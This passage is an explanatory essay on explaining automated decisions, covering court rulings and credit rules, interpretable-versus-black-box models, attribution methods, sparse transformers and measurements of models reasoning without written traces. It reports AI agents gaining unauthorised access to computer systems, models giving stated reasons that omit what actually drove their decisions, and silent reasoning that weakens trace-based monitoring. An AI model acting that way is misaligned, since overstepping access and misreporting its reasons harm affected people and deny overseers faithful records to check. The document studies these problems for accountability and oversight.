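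A second Austrian court then asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert said CK would need the personal data behind each factor, the formula for the score, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

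The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. The explanation has to let the person understand and challenge the decision. Telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

The ruling also limits when companies can withhold an explanation to protect trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that national law can't do this.

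The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as understandable. Models often leave out what influenced their decisions and give other reasons instead, so the bank can't rely on the agent's sentence about the applicant's job without other evidence that it is true. Publishing the agent's weights would not help, because nobody could understand them. The bank would have to audit how the agent treats applications in general and then explain the findings in plain words.

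The duty may still apply when another company or a person makes the final decision. The same court had already ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox. By similar reasoning, Article 22 probably still covers the agent's decisions if a bank employee approves nearly everything it recommends.

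### The smallest change that would have reversed the decision

The suggestion that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result resembles an earlier one by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They proposed telling people the smallest change to their circumstances that would have led to a different decision. They argued that this would help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change next time, without the company having to reveal its model.

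For example, a simple scoring model might give one point for each $1,000 of income and five for each year in the current job, and subtract two for each $1,000 of debt. The bank lends to anyone with at least 50 points.

| Factor | The applicant | Points | Average points of applicants who just passed | Change that would have reversed the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $42,000 | 42 | 45 | $10,000 more |
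| Time in current job | 2 years | 10 | 20 | 2 years more |
| Debt | $6,000 | −12 | −15 | $5,000 less |
| Total | | 40 | 50 | |

Any one of the three changes would have brought the applicant to 50 points. To decide which is smallest, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people, and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over factors *k* of | *x_k* − *x′_k* | / *m_k*

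Here *x* is the real application, *x′* is the changed one, and *m_k* is the median distance of people's values from the median for factor *k*. If *m_k* is $20,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and $4,000 for debt, the three changes measure 0.5, 1 and 1.25. The income change is the smallest, so the applicant would hear, "If your income had been $52,000, you would have got the loan."

With a more complicated model, a computer has to search for the change. It looks for the *x′* that minimises

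λ · ( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the changed application and *y′* is the score needed. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises large changes. Raising λ makes the search put more weight on reaching the score. Nobody has to understand how *f* works.

For the same reason, the explanation doesn't show how the bank reached its decision. A second bank that ignored jobs and debts and refused everyone who earns less than $52,000 would give this applicant the same explanation. If the applicant paid off $5,000 of debt, the first bank would lend but the second would still refuse. The explanation also gives no reason for the $52,000 threshold, so the applicant can't use it to argue that the threshold is unreasonable.

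A bank can use counterfactuals even when its agent is a language model, because it can change one detail of an application and run the agent again. It would need to run each version many times, since the decision may vary from run to run. Finding the smallest change that alters the decision is harder, because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to, say, a letter explaining a missed payment. If the agent itself proposes the counterfactual, the bank can't rely on it until someone tests it, because it is only more generated text.

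### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB (2024) states in its guidance on these forms that a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the real reason is not on the checklist, ticking the nearest one is not enough.

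Regulation B's official commentary accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a scoring model. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here the applicant is 10 points short on time in the job and only 3 short on income, so the lender would give "length of employment" as the main reason. But the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal was to income. Both explanations are true, but an applicant given the first would have a reason to stay in their job, while one given the second would have a reason to look for better pay.

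The notice can be very short. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. But the lender must include every main reason, even one that makes no sense to the applicant, and the commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, while a language model that has learned to write convincing reasons may well favor plausibility.

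If the bank's agent reads applications as text, there are no points to compare, so the bank would have to show by experiment that time in the job was one of the main factors. It can't use the system's complexity as an excuse, because the duty does not depend on the technology. According to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, the CFPB had already issued guidance that lenders using "complex algorithms" must give specific reasons like any other lender. The article also advises lenders that buy models to revise their contracts so that they can examine the models.

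The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the CFPB withdrew its guidance. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the agency repeated this guidance in May 2026, in a document numbered Circular 2026-03. That may be a confusion with Circular 2022-03, which contains the same guidance.

### Explanations under the AI Act

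Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing creditworthiness. The organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

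This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone the agent refused without human involvement would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

The agent's stated reasons might do more to satisfy this article. Suppose a loan officer is convinced by the agent's note that the applicant has been in their job only a short time, and refuses the loan. The short time in the job is then a main element of the officer's decision, even if something else led the agent to recommend a refusal. The bank could truthfully describe the agent's role and the officer's reason without telling the applicant what led to the recommendation. A court might read the article more strictly, but it contains no phrase as clear as "actually applied".

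Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. For credit, hiring and similar uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

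It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right in December 2026, and another amended provision suggests that they cannot. For most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act binds the organisations using them only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using an unchanged system from 2026 without ever owing an explanation under Article 86, although its duties under the GDPR would continue. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

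The bank also needs information from the system's developer. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

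Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly, and it doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful. A developer could probably list "writes reasons for each recommendation" as a feature, but a bank that assumed those reasons were faithful would have trouble interpreting the output properly. Results from hint tests and reruns would be much more useful to the bank.

### Telling the regulator how readable the reasoning is

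Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models also make commitments about the models themselves. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the code must send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers evaluations and safeguards, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that someone outside the company can judge the results.

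The code also calls for information relevant to whether safeguards will work, such as whether a model's reasoning trace has become less legible to people. This helps a regulator that monitors models through their traces, but a legible trace may still omit the cause of the answer. A trace can also be short and readable because the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down, which was the concern in the September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

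To give the AI Office a fuller picture, a developer could report how often traces mention planted hints and how well the model solves hard problems without a trace. That report would go to the regulator, so the loan applicant's question would remain unanswered. When the European Union amended the AI Act, it also noted that codes like this one have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption that a company has complied with the law.

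### When nobody can find out why

The need for readable reasoning may be greater when an agent causes harm than when it refuses a loan. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not make these systems harder to scrutinise. *Suspicious Minds* opens with incidents from the summer of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself.

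Legal responsibility often depends on what someone intended or should have foreseen, so the same damage can be a crime, negligence or an accident. Courts usually work this out from messages, testimony and conduct. An agent is not a defendant, but a court may need to know whether it was following its operator's instructions, pursuing a goal that its developer's training had encouraged, or making a mistake nobody could have expected. An action log shows what the agent did, but the reasoning trace may be the only record made at the time that gives evidence of why.

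The objection that traces are too unreliable to serve as evidence applies more to a trace that looks innocent than to one that sets out a harmful plan. If an agent writes that it will use a stolen password and then uses it, the trace and the log support each other. A trace that never mentions the password is weak evidence of anything, because the agent may not have needed to write about the password to use it.

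The law could also hold companies responsible for their agents' actions without establishing why the agents acted, much as it can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. That would compensate victims even if the agent's reasoning were hidden, but it would not help a court decide whether anyone had committed a crime that requires intent. It also would not satisfy a duty to explain, which requires the company to give the reason. A US lender that can't identify why its agent refused an applicant can't write an accurate notice, so it can lawfully keep refusing people only if it uses a system whose reasons it can identify.

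## Whether understandable models must be less accurate

A lender that has to know the reasons for its decisions could replace its agent with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as the points table for loan applications. The usual objection is that such a model would be less accurate, so the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't.

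### A chart without data

The best-known chart of this trade-off comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which started a programme on explainable AI in 2016. It plots how well different kinds of model perform against how easily people can understand them. Deep neural networks are at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are at the other. DARPA wanted to escape the trade-off. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, who took part in the programme, describes the basic goal as opening up opaque systems without losing performance.

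The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that its axes have no units and that comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) still included a similar chart, which it called tentative.

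Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that on such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm did. It made the final predictions more accurate by exposing errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

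### Predicting arrests with three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors into account. A program called CORELS produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
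3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

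In this test λ was 0.005, so the program added a rule only if the rule cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Finding the best possible list is hard in general, but here the program did it in under a minute.

A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error is 73% among 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 3% among the three entries that the rules need.

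Scoring systems work in a similar way. One that Rudin reproduces predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. Its printed risks match a simple formula:

risk = σ( points − 1 )

where σ again turns a number into a probability. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has two points and a risk of 73.1%.

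The comparison with COMPAS shows that the courts gain little from a secret formula, but it doesn't test a simple model against a very complex one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it. Rudin has better evidence from studies of reoffending, which have found standard and interpretable machine learning about equally accurate. The same was true in a 2018 credit-scoring contest, where an interpretable model won one of the prizes even though the organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

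Both methods are also wrong about one person in three, and both wrongly predict arrest much more often for black people than for white people. Discovering this requires data on what happened to the people concerned, because it can't be seen just by reading the three rules, which don't mention race.

### When many models fit equally well

Why should a simple model keep up at all? Rudin's answer concerns the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as all the models whose error on the training data is below some threshold:

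Rashomon set = all *f* in *F* with loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f\**) + ε

Here *F* is the class of models under consideration, *f\** is the best of them, and ε is how much extra error the developer will tolerate. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simple model can closely approximate, and that simple model would also be accurate.

Measuring the Rashomon set directly is difficult, but *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests running several standard algorithms instead and checking whether they perform about equally well. In its experiments, large Rashomon sets tended to occur with similar scores across algorithms and with simple, accurate models. Similar scores are therefore useful evidence that such a model exists, but they could have another cause, and the model would still have to be found.

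Noise helps explain why the sets are often large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the effect to how people train models. On noisy data, a complex model fits chance patterns that don't recur, so it does badly on new cases. Analysts respond by limiting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those are good. Reoffending is probably a case like this. If chance events decide enough outcomes that no model could be right more than 70% of the time, extra complexity can add very little accuracy.

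A large Rashomon set also makes decisions harder to explain fully, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. One might approve a loan applicant whom another would refuse. Rudin sees the range of models as freedom for experts to choose one they understand. But if a bank refuses the applicant and faithfully explains how its chosen model reached that decision, the explanation still omits that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

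### Where simple models fall behind

Results on other tables are mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) proposes a new kind of interpretable network and compares it with older methods on seven datasets, using scores from 0 to 1 that penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On five datasets, the better of two simple models, a decision tree or logistic regression, scored 0.015 to 0.042 below the best black box. On the other two, it scored 0.098 and 0.190 below. On the dataset with the largest gap, the new network scored 0.634, against 0.638 for the best black box. However, a neural network computes the features in its final formula, so it is debatable whether a person can follow the whole calculation.

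Accuracy also depends on which simple model a developer tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The two that usually did best at predicting a number were the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each column and sometimes for pairs of columns, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On yes/no tasks, no method was reliably best. The study included no black-box models, so it can't measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it cites earlier work by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against such a trade-off for additive models of this kind. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), however, additive models are competitive on small tables but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on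 combinations of many columns.

The most accurate methods for tables have become harder to understand. *TabArena* (2025), a running benchmark, began with neural networks and boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, in the top places. By late 2026 the leaders were large pretrained networks that read a table of past cases and predict new ones without further training. One of these scored 1,676, which put it only 11th of 99 methods, as Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, with an ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees) fixed at 1,000. A lead of *d* points means that a method should win on this share of datasets:

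share of wins = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−*d*/400) )

A lead of 676 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 98%. But the rating counts wins and ignores their size, so a method could get this score by being slightly better on almost every table. The benchmark is good evidence that the best model for a table is now usually a complex one, but a bank can't tell from it whether the difference is worth giving up a model its staff can read.

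Rudin's argument is harder to make for images because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin's solution is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to classify it. For example, it might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from, and the listed similarities determine the result. However, a deep network still calculates each similarity, so a reader learns that two heads matched but not why.

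Understandable models are harder still to build for language and open-ended tasks. Nobody has a short rule list that would let an agent read an unfamiliar website and write to a hotel. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data usually fit in a table.

An agent can still leave some of its decisions to a simple model. The travel program could use a language model to copy the fare, stops and connection time of all six flights into a table, and then let a few fixed rules choose. The rules would fully explain the choice, and the order of the list could affect it only through copying errors or ties. This works only for decisions the designers foresee.

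Rudin also proposes two possible rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would ban deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend, since it would replace general arguments about the trade-off with a measurement in each case.

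### Approximating the complex model

Many developers keep the complex model and explain it with a simpler approximation. LIME, which dates from 2016, does this for one decision at a time:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the application.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, to the results.

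The weights in the formula are the explanation. SHAP, from 2017, instead divides up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The share of factor *j* is

φ_j = sum over sets *S* without *j* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of factors and |*S*| is the number in the set *S*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the factors in *S* have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do among other people. In words, SHAP reveals the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes.

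Suppose a model estimates that applicants have, on average, a 70% chance of repaying a loan. For one applicant, knowing only their income lowers the estimate to 60%, knowing only their time in the job lowers it to 64%, and knowing both lowers it to 40%.

| Order | Change from income | Change from time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −10 | −20 |
| Job first | −24 | −6 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −17 | −13 |

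The two values add up to −30, the full difference between 70% and 40%. For a model that only adds up points, the order makes no difference. Compared with applicants who barely passed, the refused applicant in the loan example would get −3 for income, −10 for time in the job and +3 for debt. US rules let a lender use these same differences to choose its reasons.

### What the approximations can't tell you

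Part of the problem is that the values add up so neatly. Suppose three models use only income, incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and the applicant earns $50,000.

| How the estimate depends on income | Estimate at $50,000 | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0% to 100% | 50% | Helps |
| 20% below $40,000, 80% above $60,000, 50% in between | 50% | None |
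| Falls steadily from 100% to 0% | 50% | Hurts |

Each model's average output is also 50%, so SHAP gives income a value of zero in all three. An applicant can't tell from that value whether a raise would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. Their result covers every method whose values add up to the output minus the average and which, when a model has no interactions between factors, treats each factor separately. Suppose someone uses such values to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near a given case, such as whether its output rises with income. If the model could be any of a fairly rich class, which includes ordinary neural networks, then

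specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and no method of using the values is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on networks trained on real tables and images. SHAP was close to guessing, both at finding which way to change a factor and at finding whether it mattered at all. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables but not on images. The researchers recommend running the model repeatedly with the factor changed, which tests its effect directly. SHAP is still correct for a different purpose, dividing up the gap between this output and the average.

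LIME is less reliable further from the case it explains, and the developer picks the range of copies it uses. With the second model in the table, copies within $5,000 of the applicant's income would suggest that income is irrelevant, while copies within $30,000 would suggest that more income helps. Each explanation is right for its own range, but an applicant who saw only the first wouldn't learn that earning just over $60,000 would raise the estimate to 80%.

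Rudin objects more broadly that an approximation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know when. Even an approximation that agrees closely can mislead readers about what information the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, rather than race itself. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a network used, can be equally unhelpful. In one example, the map for labelling a photograph "husky" looks almost the same as the map for labelling it "flute".

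Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, turn such objections into a case against explaining black boxes to win users' trust. They argue that if an approximation were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box, and that anything less faithful shouldn't be called an explanation. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes and certify it. Their argument is weaker than it seems, because faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, and a rough account with known errors can still be useful. Refused applicants also need a reason for the decision, which certification doesn't provide.

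### Why complexity resists explanation

Afroogh and colleagues' view is close to an older idea, Bonini's paradox, named after the business professor Charles Bonini. The paradox is that as a model of a complicated system becomes more complete, it becomes as hard to understand as the system. An explanation of a neural network is a kind of model, so the paradox applies to it too.

If a model decides applications using 20 yes/no factors, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible applications, and the model could accept or refuse each one independently. Describing such a model exactly usually takes about a million bits, or some 44 pages of text, so a one-page explanation of nearly any of these models has to leave something out. But trained models learn regularities, which is why three rules can sometimes replace 130 factors. A network with billions of weights may also compute something much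 simpler than its size suggests, but researchers have to examine each model to find out.

Even a short explanation can be hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts about a case that guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with five or more risk points, and an applicant has four for a missed payment, three for a new job, two for high debt and one for having no savings. To find a smallest sufficient reason, the bank only has to sort the points and add them up from the largest until they reach five. Here, the missed payment and the new job are enough.

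In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so sorting doesn't work. With 20 yes/no factors, checking whether a particular five are enough to determine the decision can take 32,768 runs, one for each combination of the other 15. There are 15,504 sets of five, so checking them all could take about 508 million runs. Better methods exist for many networks, but Barceló and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method can be fast for all of them.

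| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| With some facts fixed, how many possible cases get a yes? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

A decision diagram is a more general form of decision tree. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for ordinary trees. In practice this matters less, because the tests along the path to a tree's answer already form a sufficient reason, though not always the smallest. The second row is relevant to the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for refused applicants. With a neural network, a search may find a change that would reverse the refusal without finding the smallest such change.

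### Training a language model to be readable

The trade-off is easier to study if researchers can adjust how understandable a network is and measure the effect on its accuracy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to trace.

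They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well, freezing the removed parts at their average activity. The remaining parts and their connections are the circuit for that task. Among models that predicted code equally well overall, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which type it is, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text.

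A second circuit gave the researchers a prediction they could test, which is a much stricter check than asking whether a circuit looks sensible. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

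With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models worse at predicting code but easier to understand. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made them both more accurate and easier to understand. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

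A readable circuit can also be unfaithful. A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the removal step can create circuits the model doesn't use. On a nonsense task, where the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, about 30 parts of a model were enough for over 95% accuracy. In another test, the full model usually chose correctly between "him" and "her" even when both people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the circuits extracted from it almost always got those sentences wrong, so the model can't have been using them. The post attributes the problem to the method of removing parts, not to sparse training itself.

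*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited the active neurons rather than the weights, allowing only 8 of 8,192 in each layer for each token. Another AI model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 does not reduce performance if the layers are about 2.3 times as wide. That would be far less overhead than OpenAI's method requires, but the estimate comes from a five-layer model trained on short children's stories.

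Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work with an existing model instead of training a new one. They replace a table of its weights with the product of two tables that are mostly zeros, then look for circuits in those. This preserved the model's behaviour about as well as rival methods did, used less than 1% of their training data, and gave circuits with fewer connections. They replaced only one table in a model with 27 billion parameters, and replaced every such table only in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

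## Models that solve more without writing it down

Sparse training makes small models easier to read, but the most capable models are becoming harder to follow because they can solve more and more problems without writing any steps. This silent reasoning is multi-step problem solving that happens entirely in the activations. If the travel program compares six flights silently, its trace may contain little more than the flight it chose.

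### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

Researchers measure silent reasoning by how long the same problems take people. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe the method they and their colleagues used in a June 2026 study called *Think Fast*. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) It has four steps:

1. Make the model answer each question without writing any reasoning first.
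2. Estimate how long the question takes a person with pencil, paper and a calculator but no AI.
3. Fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

That time is the model's time horizon. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + ( *t* / *h* )^*b* )

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is 3 minutes and *b* is 0.5, the model solves 67% of 45-second problems, 50% of 3-minute problems and 33% of 12-minute problems. A 3-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model is reliable up to 3 minutes or helpless beyond them.

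The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. As a check, the researchers measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each problem. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days, and GPT-5.5 could silently solve problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

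Written reasoning improved faster over the same period. An earlier study found that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could write out their steps. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later progress came from reasoning that models wrote down. Models may therefore still have needed their traces for the hardest work, even as they could do more reasoning silently.

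Human minutes are a rough unit, partly because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for some tasks from examples of real human times. A task that takes a person a long time, such as adding a long column of numbers, may need few sequential steps from a model, and some questions test recall more than reasoning. The horizon measures what a model can do when it has to work without writing out its reasoning, so it doesn't show what the model does when free to write.

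Ward and colleagues think that 3 minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as which of several visible options to take. Choosing one of six flights on a page is that kind of decision. They think 3 minutes is probably too short for complex long-term planning. Based on the trend up to GPT-5.5, they expected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030.

### A model that outgrew the test

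OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the researchers soon ran it on 37 of their task sets. It scored at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them.

| Task, with no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
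| ARC-AGI-2 (visual pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Many of the largest gains were on tasks that need several steps in sequence. A small part of the difference may come from a new prompt, in which the researchers instructed Astra to answer from immediate recall. This helped it reason without writing.

Turning these scores into a horizon was much harder. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra got at least 98% on ten of the task sets, and that the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. Fitting a curve to the scores gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary task sets that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes (range 8 minutes to an hour). Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes,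 and they cite a maths-only estimate of 30 minutes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

A commenter on the post asked what justified the zeros. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at problems that take people days. That seems right, but the estimate also depends on how many such tasks the researchers imagine and how long they are. It is 43 minutes with three sets starting at 4 hours, and 13 minutes with twenty sets starting at 1 hour. The notes to the post also give a median of only 2 to 3 minutes across the 16 task sets that gave usable results individually, and recommend comparing that figure, not the 2.5 hours, with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. But the median is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the tasks on which Astra did best.

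The increase in raw scores is therefore better established than any estimate in minutes. If the guess of 15 to 40 minutes is right, Astra passed the forecast for 2028 more than a year early. At one doubling every 373 days, rising from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to that range would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years, but Astra came out about five months after GPT-5.5. The 3-minute figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

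Astra's accuracy on competition maths also rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 500, to the prompt. The effect was small or absent on most other tasks and negative on one. Rows of dots had not helped the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023. The numbers must help by giving Astra more room to calculate in parallel, because their content is fixed in advance and so can't carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom.

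### Running the same layers twice

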